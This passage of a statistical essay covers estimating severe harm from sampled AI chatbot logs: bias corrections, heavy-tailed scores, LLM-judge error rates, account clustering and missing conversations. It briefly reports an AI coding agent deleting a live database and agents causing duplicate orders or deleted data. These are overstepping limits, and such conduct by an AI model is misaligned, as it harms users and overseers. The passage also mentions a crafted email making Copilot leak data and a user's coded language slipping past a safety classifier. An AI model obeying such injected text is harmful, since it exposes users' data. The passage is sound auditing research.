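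The correction reduces the error only while the average overshoot is more than a quarter of M, which holds up to a λ of about 2.34. In the simulations, the relative efficiency was 96 at λ = 2.5 and 99 at λ = 3, so an auditor who expects more than two or three severe conversations in the sample would gain almost no accuracy from the correction. The possible loss is also small, since the relative efficiency never exceeds about 104.

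An auditor usually can't tell from the sample whether the correction will reduce the error or increase it. Finding one severe conversation in a sample of 10,000 is compatible with a λ from 0.025 to 5.6. At 0.025, the correction removes three-quarters of the mean squared error, but it also removes half of the severe harm from the estimate. At 5.6, it slightly increases the error.

Subtracting half of M is a good compromise over this range. If the auditor knew λ, the best amount to subtract would be the average overshoot, which is 77% of M at λ = 0.5, 58% at λ = 1, 50% at a λ of about 1.26 and 3% at λ = 5. Favre Martinoz and colleagues also tested a cruder rule, which replaces the largest value in the sample with the second largest. In the example log, this rule would turn a lone severe conversation into a mild one but change nothing if the sample contained two severe conversations. With samples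 of 100, its relative efficiency was 122 in the population with 1% outliers and 131 in the one with 2%.

The rule fails when severe cases differ greatly in influence. In the French sales data, a relative efficiency of 47 at a sample of 100 corresponds to a λ of about 0.29. If the rule held, relative efficiency would be about 75 at a sample of 300 and about 90 at 500, but it was 65 and 76. Tripling the sample brought in more large companies, but also larger ones, so the estimate still depended on a few companies.

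### When the tail is heavy

Beaumont and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent, meaning that its error becomes negligible relative to the total as the sample grows. They also conclude that it becomes equivalent to the unbiased estimate. The proof assumes that the error of the unbiased estimate is of the order of N/√n, where N is the number of conversations in the log and n is the number in the sample, and that the largest conditional bias in the sample is of the order of N/n. The correction is then smaller than the sampling error by a factor of about √n.

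Both conditions fail if severities follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index α between 1 and 2. The largest of n scores grows in proportion to n^(1/α), and after weighting it contributes an amount of the order of N × n^(1/α − 1). When α is below 2, the sampling error of the unbiased estimate is of that same order. Both amounts still shrink relative to the total, so the corrected estimate remains consistent. But the correction no longer shrinks relative to the sampling error. However many conversations the auditor reads, the bias stays about as important as it was. (When α is above 2, the largest score still grows with the sample, which breaks the second condition as stated, but it grows slowly enough that the conclusion survives.)

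The next table applies this to the severe part of a log. It shows half of the expected largest contribution as a share of the expected severe harm. Both expected values are averages over all the logs that such a process could produce.

| Expected severe count (λ) | All scores equal | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |

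If all severe scores are equal, doubling the sample halves the understatement. With an α of 1.5, the auditor needs eight times as many readings to halve it, and with an α of 1.2, 64 times as many.

The correction is also more useful when the tail is heavy. Chow and Teugels showed in 1978 that the sum and the maximum of independent draws with finite variance become independent as the number of draws grows, a result that *The limit theorems on extreme order statistics and partial sums* (Li and Tan, 2023) builds on. The worst case in a large sample then gives almost no information about whether the estimated total is too high, so subtracting half of that case only adds bias. If α is below 2, the sum and the maximum stay dependent because an occasional enormous value outweighs all the others combined, as *Joint sum-max limit for a class of long-range dependent processes* (Bai and Tang, 2023)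 explains. A huge worst case is then evidence that the estimate is too high, and lowering the estimate can improve it at any sample size. This fits the French data, where the gain faded slowly.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in estimates that weight each observation by the inverse of a probability. Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, examine the case where some probabilities are close to zero, which makes a few weights enormous. With a tail index between 1 and 2, the estimate converges more slowly than usual and its limiting distribution isn't normal. Trimming the observations with the smallest probabilities adds a bias that may not become negligible relative to the sampling error, even in large samples. Ma and Wang estimate this bias and remove it. They build confidence intervals by recomputing the estimate on smaller subsamples, because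 the ordinary bootstrap fails here.

In *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects*, Chaudhuri and Hill (2024) trim the largest weighted values instead of the smallest probabilities. They then estimate what they removed using a power-law model of the tail, and add it back. In their simulations, this gave low bias after trimming very few observations. A harm auditor could in principle restore missing severe harm in the same way. But the correction requires estimating the tail from the largest sampled values, and an audit with one or two severe conversations has too few large values to do this.

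### Squared error rewards ignoring rare harm

The absurd rule of always reporting zero severe harm can also have a better (lower) relative efficiency than either estimator. Its error is always −λM, so its relative efficiency is 100λ. This is lower than the unbiased estimate's when λ is below 1, and lower than the conditional-bias estimator's when λ is below about 0.67.

If an auditor reads 5,000 conversations from the example log, λ is 0.5. The conditional-bias estimator then has a relative efficiency of 59, and always reporting zero does better, at 50. With 1,000 conversations, the conditional-bias estimator is at 33 and always reporting zero is at 10. The rarer severe harm is, the better leaving it out performs on squared error, because an error of a given size counts the same whether it comes from a false alarm or from missing all the harm. A relative efficiency of 59 is therefore a poor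 reason on its own to adopt the conditional-bias estimator, since the same reasoning would support reporting zero without reading the log.

Squared error treats overstatement and understatement alike only when errors are measured as differences. *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes* (2024) points out that it is asymmetric for positive quantities, where errors are more naturally measured as multiples. If the true harm is 1,000,000, an estimate ten times too high is off by 9,000,000 and one ten times too low is off by 900,000, so the squared error of the first is 100 times that of the second. For someone who thinks of harm in orders of magnitude, squared error therefore strongly favors low estimates.

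### Penalising understatement more

Statisticians have loss functions for problems in which one kind of error is worse than the other. A common one is the linex loss, which *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) recommends considering when, for instance, underestimating a high water level is worse than overestimating it:

L(u) = exp(cu) − cu − 1,

where u is the estimate minus the truth. When c is negative, the loss grows exponentially with understatement but only about linearly with overstatement. When c is close to zero, it is almost proportional to squared error.

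The table applies the linex loss to the severe harm in the example log. The error u is measured as a share of that harm, so u is −1 for an estimate of zero and 1 for an estimate of twice the truth. Each figure is a rule's average loss as a percentage of the unbiased estimate's average loss.

| Loss | Missing all severe harm, compared with doubling it | Conditional-bias estimator | Always reporting zero |
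|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | equally bad | 79 | 100 |
| Linex, c = −1 | about 2 times as bad | 94 | 162 |
| Linex, c = −2 | about 4 times as bad | 102 | 208 |

Even a mild preference against understatement rules out reporting zero. The conditional-bias estimator does better than the unbiased estimate only if missing the severe harm is less than about three times as bad as doubling it. An auditor could reasonably put that ratio above or below three, so whether to recommend the estimator depends on a value judgement that the simulations don't address.

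*The use of precautionary loss functions in risk analysis* (Norstrøm, 1996) proposes loss functions that approach infinity as the estimate approaches zero, so that an analyst can never report zero risk. In a harm audit, such a loss function would require adding something to the estimate when the sample contains no severe conversations. Neither the unbiased estimate nor the conditional-bias estimator does this.

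*Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) justifies deliberately high flood predictions on the ground that preparing for a flood often costs less than recovering from one. Similar reasoning suits an audit in which a high estimate triggers a closer look at the log, which takes little effort. It is weaker if a high estimate leads a company to withdraw a chatbot that many people rely on for support. A regulator and a developer may also weigh overestimating and underestimating harm differently, so an estimate built on one party's loss function is of little use to the other. It is better to publish an estimate that doesn't depend on a loss function, along with a bound on the unseen severe cases, and let each party decide how cautious to be.

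### A developer's interest in low figures

The conditional-bias estimator has no cut-off that a developer could adjust to lower the reported harm, but it gives the developer a reason to read fewer conversations.

A smaller sample lowers the corrected estimate on average, whereas it only makes the unbiased estimate less reliable. The example log contains 1,000,000 points of severe harm. The corrected estimate of that harm averages about 950,000 if the auditor reads 100,000 conversations, 684,000 if they read 10,000, and 524,000 if they read 1,000. A developer could therefore cut the reported severe harm almost in half by reading 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. Anyone who accepts the corrected estimate from a developer should also set a minimum sample size.

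Limiting extreme values, or changing how they are limited, can also change a conclusion. *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences* (Chao, Hu and Huang, 2026) reanalysed a study of a US reform that moved some investment advisers from federal to state oversight. The outcome was complaints per 100 advisers.

| Treatment of extreme values | Estimated effect of the reform | Standard error | p-value |
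|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.18 |
| One pair of cut-offs for all the data | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| Separate cut-offs for each group and period | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

Limiting the extremes cut the estimated effect by more than half. Only the middle version is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chao and colleagues caution that these differences don't show which version is closest to the truth. They also found that the original study's stated cut-offs were 1% at each end, but its published code used 1% at the bottom and 2% at the top. Even careful researchers can make this kind of mistake, so an auditor should publish the code as well as the description.

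Limiting extreme values can understate the benefit of a safeguard as well as the total harm. *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data* (2026) simulated experiments on a population in which the top 1% of units held 40% of the total. With a single cut-off for all units, winsorization removed 56% of a treatment effect that lay in the tail, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time. The conditional-bias estimator has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose a developer halves the number of severe conversations in the example log and audits it before and after with 10,000 readings each. The true reduction is 500,000, but the corrected estimates fall by only about 381,000 on average.

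### Bias that adds up

When categories are corrected separately, their sum is too low because each category has a smaller λ than the whole sample, and the correction removes the most when λ is small. The problem was mild in the five strata that Favre Martinoz and colleagues simulated. The sum of the corrected strata was 5.7% too low, compared with 2.8% for a single correction. It was still more accurate than the unbiased estimate, with a relative efficiency of 87 (the single correction's was 81).

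The problem can be worse under the λ rule. Suppose the auditor reads 100,000 conversations from the example log, and the severe ones fall evenly into ten categories, so that λ is 1 in each. Correcting every category gives each a relative efficiency of 79, which looks like an improvement. But the sum of the categories leaves out 32% of the severe harm on average, and its relative efficiency is about 169. The random errors partly cancel when the auditor adds the categories, but the biases don't, because they are all in the same direction. Correcting the total once instead leaves out 5% of the severe harm and gives a relative efficiency of 102.

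Adding up estimates across months has the same effect as adding them up across categories. If an auditor corrects each monthly estimate for logs like the example log, the total for the first three months is about as accurate as the total from the unbiased estimates. From the fourth month on, the corrected running total is less accurate, and by the end of the year its relative efficiency is about 189.

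Calibration adjusts the category estimates to match a total that is corrected only once. How well this works depends on how the auditor spreads the adjustment across the categories. In the simulation by Favre Martinoz and colleagues, the sampling fractions ranged from 1% in the first stratum to 80% in the fifth. The table shows the bias for these two strata, with relative efficiency in parentheses.

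| Method | Stratum sampled at 1% | Stratum sampled at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate correction, no calibration | −11.9% (57) | −1.5% (97) |
| Calibration by one factor for all strata | −9.1% (60) | +1.5% (104) |
| Calibration mostly of thinly sampled strata | −0.9% (67) | −0.8% (97) |

Using one factor pushed the estimate for the well-sampled stratum above its true value, although it had been nearly right before. The last method made the largest adjustments where the original correction had removed the most. For a harm audit, this means raising the estimates for categories in which the auditor read few conversations and barely changing those for well-covered categories.

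However, calibration can't restore the gain in accuracy. The auditor has to correct at the highest level at which anyone will add up the figures, and λ may be too large there for the correction to help. The example with ten categories has an overall λ of 10, so the calibrated table's total is very slightly less accurate than the unbiased one. A yearly total built from twelve monthly samples has a λ of 12, with the same result. The correction can still improve the separate monthly or category figures for readers who use one of them alone.

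### What can be said for the correction

An unbiased estimate can mislead as well. In 8% of samples from the example log, the auditor finds three or more severe conversations, and the unbiased estimate is 3,100,000 or more, although the true total is 1,100,000. A company that saw such a figure might withdraw a useful product or move staff away from a more serious problem. If the next month's sample contained no severe conversations, the estimate would fall to 100,000, and managers might attribute the drop to whatever they had changed.

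The correction helps only modestly here. With three severe conversations in the sample, it lowers the estimate from 3,100,000 to about 2,600,000, still more than twice the truth. It can remove at most about half of the increase caused by a single severe case. The better argument for using it is that the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain. When severe cases turn out to be common, it raises the mean squared error by about 4% at worst under the λ rule, and it can remove more than half of the error when they are rare. Other simple rules carry a much larger risk. When Favre Martinoz and colleagues lowered the three largest values in each sample to the fourth largest, the relative efficiency reached 232 in one of the populations with outliers.

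The auditor can publish both estimates. The difference between them is about half of what the worst conversation contributed, so a reader who sees 1,100,000 beside 600,600 can work out that a single conversation accounts for about a million points of the first figure. Anyone adding up estimates across months, categories or companies should use the unbiased one. The corrected one is a reasonable second estimate for someone who has only this audit, provided it is labeled with the direction of its bias.

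### The redesigned sample

The correction works best when an audit has already counted most of the severe harm directly. In the redesigned sample, the auditor reads every flagged conversation, so the correction doesn't change the 900,000 points of harm in those conversations. It applies only to the 100 severe conversations that the classifier missed, for which λ is 0.05.

In 95% of samples, the auditor draws none of these, and the estimate stays at about 1,000,000 with or without the correction. In most of the other samples, the auditor draws one, and the correction lowers the estimate from about 3,000,000 to about 2,000,000. The correction reduces the root mean squared error from 447,000 to about 242,000. On average, the corrected estimate is about 49,000 too low, or 4.4% of the total harm. The relative efficiency was higher in the simple random sample, at 79 compared with 29 here, but the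 understatement there was 29% of the total.

These figures depend on the classifier. The next table keeps the number of flagged conversations at 5,000 and changes only how many severe ones the classifier missed.

| Severe conversations missed | Root mean squared error, unbiased | Root mean squared error, corrected | Total harm left out on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 142,000 | 73,000 | 0.5% |
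| 100 | 447,000 | 242,000 | 4.4% |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 665,000 | 20% |

Ignoring any severe conversation found among the unflagged ones would still give a lower squared error. If the classifier misses 100 severe conversations, the estimate that ignores them is always about 100,000 too low, but its root mean squared error is less than half that of the corrected estimate. However, ignoring them would discard the only evidence in the sample that the classifier misses severe harm. The corrected estimate rises by about a million when the auditor finds such a conversation, which is enough to prompt a search for others like it.

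## Whether labels, linked conversations and missing logs break the assumptions

Survey statisticians normally check an extreme value before deciding how much it should count. *Robust inference in two-phase sampling with application to unit nonresponse* (Haziza and Beaumont, 2011) describes influential units as "legitimate observations", meaning that the values are large but correct. Business surveys also start from a register meant to list every firm. An auditor of AI conversations often lacks both checked values and a complete list, because a language model may have assigned the scores and some conversations may no longer exist. Wrong scores or missing conversations can distort the estimate by more than the conditional-bias correction changes it.

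### False alarms

Suppose a language-model judge scores the sample from the example log. It labels every severe conversation correctly but wrongly marks 1 in 10,000 of the others as severe. Across the whole log, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, as many as there are real severe conversations. The estimated total would therefore average about 2,100,000 instead of 1,100,000. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong total without correcting the error.

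When the false alarm is the only conversation marked severe, capping influence halves its effect, so it adds about 500,000 to the conditional-bias estimate, compared with 1,000,000 to the unbiased one. If the sample also contains a real severe conversation, the false alarm adds about 1,000,000 to both estimates, because the correction removes only half of one case in total. The correction treats errors and real cases the same way, so it would have reduced a real case by the same amount. Averaged over all samples, the conditional-bias estimate is about 1,670,000, still 50% above the true total.

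A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is also optimistic. In the blinded review by Stamatis and colleagues, the judge flagged all six conversations with a confirmed risk of suicide or self-harm, but also 5 of the other 594, a false-alarm rate of 0.84%. At that rate, the example log would produce about 84,000 false alarms and an estimated total of about 85 million. The comparison is crude, because their judge detects signs of risk, not severe harm, and they deliberately set it to flag too much. But only 6 of its 11 flags were correct, even though risk was 100 times as common in their sample as severe harm is in the example log.

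### Re-reading every severe case

People can remove the false alarms by re-reading each sampled conversation that the judge marks severe. In a sample of 10,000, they would re-read about two conversations at the lower false-alarm rate and about 85 at the higher one. They should do this before the auditor computes the conditional biases, because the highest score in the sample determines the correction.

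Human readers make mistakes too. The clinicians who checked flagged conversations for Stamatis and colleagues agreed on 332 of 343, and a third psychologist settled the other 11. With a weight of 1,000, one such disagreement about a severe case would shift the estimated total in the example log by a million points, so it is worth having a second reader.

Re-reading flagged conversations does not find the severe ones that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reported a recall of about 0.2 for a judge monitoring transaction agents, meaning that it caught about a fifth of the real problems. At that recall, an auditor who re-read only the flagged conversations would count, on average, about 200,000 of the 1,000,000 points of severe harm. Some misses are understandable. One user in the study by Stamatis and colleagues invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of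 risk, and later messages that used only the code did not trigger the safety classifier.

Suppose the judge scores a million random conversations from the example log. People then check every flagged conversation and read a random 10,000 of the unflagged ones to look for misses. Each missed severe conversation they find represents about 100 missed severe conversations in the judge's sample and about 1,000 in the log.

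| Share of severe conversations that the judge finds | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|
| 20% | 895,000 |
| 90% | 329,000 |
| 99% | 137,000 |
| 100% | 95,000 |

Without a judge, 10,000 human readings give a standard error of 1,000,000. A judge that finds only one in five severe conversations barely reduces this error, even if it scores a million conversations.

### Correcting for known error rates

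An auditor who knows how often the judge errs can correct the count without finding the individual errors. Let θ be the true share of severe conversations and p the share that the judge marks severe. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of severe conversations it marks severe, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves unmarked. Real cases and false alarms together make up p:

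p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the human labelling to shorten it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports error rates for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a test set of 164 pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so q₁ was 0.871 and q₀ was 0.968. If a judge with these error rates called 10% of all pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. If it called 3% similar, the corrected share would be slightly below zero, because the judge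 would be expected to call 3.2% similar even if none were.

Severe harm in the example log is rare enough to cause this problem. To correct for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor has to know that rate very precisely. If people label 10,000 harmless conversations to measure it, they will find one false alarm on average, and the uncertainty in the rate alone will add a standard error of about 1,000,000 to the total. Using those 10,000 readings to estimate the total directly would give the same standard error. Reducing the added error to 100,000 would take a million labels, and re-reading the flagged conversations is much less work.

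Once people have confirmed the flags, no false alarms remain and the formula reduces to θ = p/q₁. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the auditor multiplies the confirmed count by five. *Catching One in Five* points out that this fails when the judge flags no cases, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. Without human labels, such a judge's rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. The paper also estimates that the judge undercounts by a factor of three to six, but calls this only an order-of-magnitude illustration because it measured recall per type of failure, while the judge's rate was per turn.

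Measuring sensitivity requires known severe cases, which are scarce. Stamatis and colleagues had six, so the 95% interval for their judge's sensitivity was 54% to 100%. They used that interval to adjust their three confirmed failures to between 3 and 5.5 in 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge misses failures no more often than it misses other conversations involving risk. It may well miss them more often, since the judge could also miss a veiled remark that the chatbot missed.

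*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when q₀ + q₁ − 1 is small, as it is for a weak judge. Reusing error rates measured on one model's conversations for another model assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. A developer that releases a new model should therefore measure the error rates again.

### Conversations from one account

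A scammer who runs the same scheme every day could produce hundreds of severe conversations. This repetition doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate if the auditor samples conversations individually. In the design-based view, only the choice of sample is random, so 1,000 severe conversations from ten people give the same standard error as 1,000 from 1,000 different people.

Links between conversations matter a great deal if the auditor samples accounts and reads every conversation in each. Suppose the example log comes from a million accounts with about ten conversations each, and the auditor samples 1,000 accounts.

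| Severe conversations per offending account | Offending accounts | Standard error, sampling conversations | Standard error, sampling accounts | Chance that the account sample includes an offending account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 3,200,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1% |

In the last row, a single offending account adds 100 million to the estimate, and 99% of samples contain no such account. Sampling accounts may still be necessary for harms that build up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues found that, even within a conversation, the risky behaviours they track persisted across neighbouring replies far more often than they would if the replies were independent.

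The auditor can also sample conversations and, whenever one is severe, read the rest of that account's history. An account with 100 severe conversations has about a 9.5% chance of being found, so its weight is about 10.5. Using a weight of 1,000 for every conversation in the history would inflate the estimate almost a hundredfold. With the right weight, the standard error is about 975,000, hardly better than before, but the auditor learns that one person is responsible for 100 cases, and the developer can act on that.

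### Influential clusters in the US census

*What the Census Bureau's Coverage Evaluation Programs Tell Us About Differential Undercount* (Hogan and Robinson, 1993) describes how the US Census Bureau checked the 1990 census by interviewing people again in a random sample of blocks and comparing their answers with the census records. From this check, the bureau estimated a net undercount of 1.6%. Zaslavsky, Schenker and Belin (2001) found that some clusters had extreme influence on such estimates because of very large weights and large local errors in the census.

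Their remedy measures each cluster's influence on the estimate and uses the Huber function or a similar rule to reduce the weights of the most influential ones. This lowered the estimated variance more than limiting the weights alone did, and also lowered the estimated mean squared error. They argue that the rule must be fixed in advance, so that nobody has to justify adjusting weights by judgement after seeing the results. They also warn of bias when influence is asymmetric. This bias is somewhat limited in a census check, because some clusters contain many people the census missed and others many it counted wrongly, whereas severe harm can only raise a total.

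Before the U.S. Census Bureau finished processing the data for the 2000 census, it decided that no cluster outside American Indian reservations could contribute a net error of more than 75,000 people. This was half the 1990 limit because the sample was about twice as large. Only one of more than 10,000 clusters exceeded the limit, and the bureau reduced its contribution from 77,975 to 75,000. An auditor could limit each account's contribution in the same way, but if ten accounts cause nearly all the harm, a limit low enough to stabilize the estimate would also exclude most of the harm.

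### One incident across many agents

An incident can also span many agent runs. For example, 700 agents working for different customers could exchange messages and join in a single attack on a company's network.

If the auditor scored each of the 700 runs for the harm of the whole attack, the estimated total would include that harm 700 times on average, so the scores have to add up to the harm of one attack. Dividing the harm equally among the runs also makes the estimate less variable. With one run in 1,000 sampled, assigning all the harm to a single run gives a standard error of about 32 times the attack's harm, while dividing it among 700 runs gives about 1.2 times. However, the auditor has to know how many runs took part, which a single transcript is unlikely to show. Shared account numbers or records of messages between agents would help the auditor count them.

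Sampling incidents directly would avoid the division, but a deployment log doesn't list them. Public registries do, but they have other drawbacks. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) combined 602 candidate reports into 487 records, counting each campaign as one record however many artifacts it involved. Shares calculated from the registry therefore measure how common a feature is among records, not among the people affected.

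Records can also be linked through their source. Of 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The 95% interval for that share is 20% to 29% if the records are treated as independent, but 15% to 38% if records from the same website are treated as a cluster. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm, and leaving it out raises the share to 31%.

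### Missing conversations

Users may delete conversations or refuse to let anyone study them, and a developer may have promised some business customers not to keep their data. The stored log is then incomplete for an auditor who wants to estimate the harm from all use in a period. Survey statisticians have the same problem with people who don't answer, and *A note on the concept of invariance in two-phase sampling designs* says that they often treat respondents as a second sample drawn from the original sample.

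Let rᵢ be the chance that conversation i is available to read. Each available conversation in the sample gets the weight 1/(πᵢrᵢ), which makes the estimated total unbiased if the rᵢ are correct and none is zero. Haziza and Beaumont extend conditional bias to this case by adding a term for the second stage:

Bᵢ = Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ / (πᵢπⱼ) − 1) yⱼ + (1/πᵢ)(1/rᵢ − 1) yᵢ.

The first term is the conditional bias from sampling, and the second comes from missing conversations. Suppose 30% of conversations are missing at random from a Poisson sample of the example log. For a severe conversation, the first term is 999,000 and the second is about 429,000, so the missing data increase its influence by about 43%. The second term doesn't vanish in a take-all stratum, where πᵢ is 1, because an available conversation still represents missing ones. The estimator keeps its form. *Robust Inference in Two-phase Sampling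 Designs with Application to Unit Nonresponse* (Favre-Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, 2016) gives the full method.

Nobody knows rᵢ, and *Model-Assisted Estimators under Nonresponse* (2022) makes the same point about response probabilities in surveys. The auditor has to estimate it from information recorded for both available and missing conversations, such as date, length or account type. One method groups conversations with similar predicted availability and uses the share available in each group as the estimate of rᵢ. The second term of the conditional bias then depends on how far a conversation's score lies above its group's mean.

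Beaumont, Favre Martinoz and Haziza (2013), in *Traitement des unités influentes dans les enquêtes en présence de non-réponse totale*, tested a correction for influential units on three artificial populations of 5,000 units, with 30% of answers missing on average. In two populations, relative efficiency was between 52 and 64, with biases between −0.6% and −1.3%. In the third, the correction made almost no difference. The chance of an answer depended on a variable the statisticians knew, so the test does not cover cases where the content of an answer affects whether it is missing.

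Harmful conversations may be more likely to be missing from a harm audit, because a fraudster has an obvious reason to delete them and a person in crisis may delete them out of shame. If 30% of all conversations are missing, an auditor with no other information might divide every weight by 0.7.

| Share of severe conversations missing | Average estimate (truth: 1,100,000) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,100,000 |
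| 50% | 814,000 |
| 80% | 386,000 |
| 95% | 171,000 |

An auditor can't tell from the available conversations which row is right, and the conditional-bias correction lowers the estimate further in every row. The estimate could also be too high if a developer keeps flagged conversations longer than others, because severe ones would then be overrepresented. An auditor can publish a table like this one to show readers how much the estimate depends on the assumption. It would be better if the developer stored a risk score for each conversation before deleting it, if its privacy promises allow that. The auditor could then estimate availability separately for high-risk conversations, though this wouldn't help with severe ones that the classifier scored as harmless.

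The two-phase method also assumes that conversations go missing independently. But one opt-out can remove a user's whole history, and one contract can remove every conversation from a large company. If a company's conversations are never available, rᵢ is zero and no weight can correct for them. The auditor should then leave that company out of the stated population and report how much use it accounts for.

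### Harm that the transcript doesn't show

Even a complete and correctly labelled log may not show whether anyone came to harm. Akpinar and colleagues point out that measuring changes in users' beliefs or wellbeing requires information that usage data do not contain, such as data from a trial that follows users over time.

A conversation can also look harmful when nobody was hurt. Kumar and colleagues contrast a coding agent on the platform Replit, which reportedly deleted a live database, with an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Of the registry's 285 records of research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, only 5 involved actual harm. An auditor reading a log could easily score a researcher's test as a severe attack.

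Harm from agents is easier to check because it often leaves traces in other systems. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code failed partway through a task in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. The agents had already changed something, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, before they rewrote the code and continued. They compared the databases before and after, and estimated that about a quarter of confirmed cases ended in harm, such as a duplicate order or deleted data. A rule that checked only for repeated actions in the record of the agent's calls found just 41% of the harm, though 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful. It could not detect an order for the wrong product if the agent placed it only once.

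Their database records also had gaps. The first version skipped large tables, so it missed changes to shopping carts. They initially labelled seven episodes harmless because the agents had written to tables the records didn't cover. An auditor with access to such records should use them, but should also test them on cases where the harm is already known.

When the harm is to people, a severity score usually has to be an expected value. Suppose each severe conversation in the example log has a 1% chance of leading to an outcome that scores 100,000 and otherwise causes no harm. Its expected harm is still 1,000. If the auditor could follow up every sampled user and scored only outcomes that occurred, 99% of samples would contain none, and the standard error would be about 10,000,000. Scoring each severe conversation at 1,000 keeps the standard error at 1,000,000, but the 1% has to come from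 evidence outside the log. If the real chance is 0.2%, the estimate of severe harm is five times too high, and reading more conversations won't correct it.
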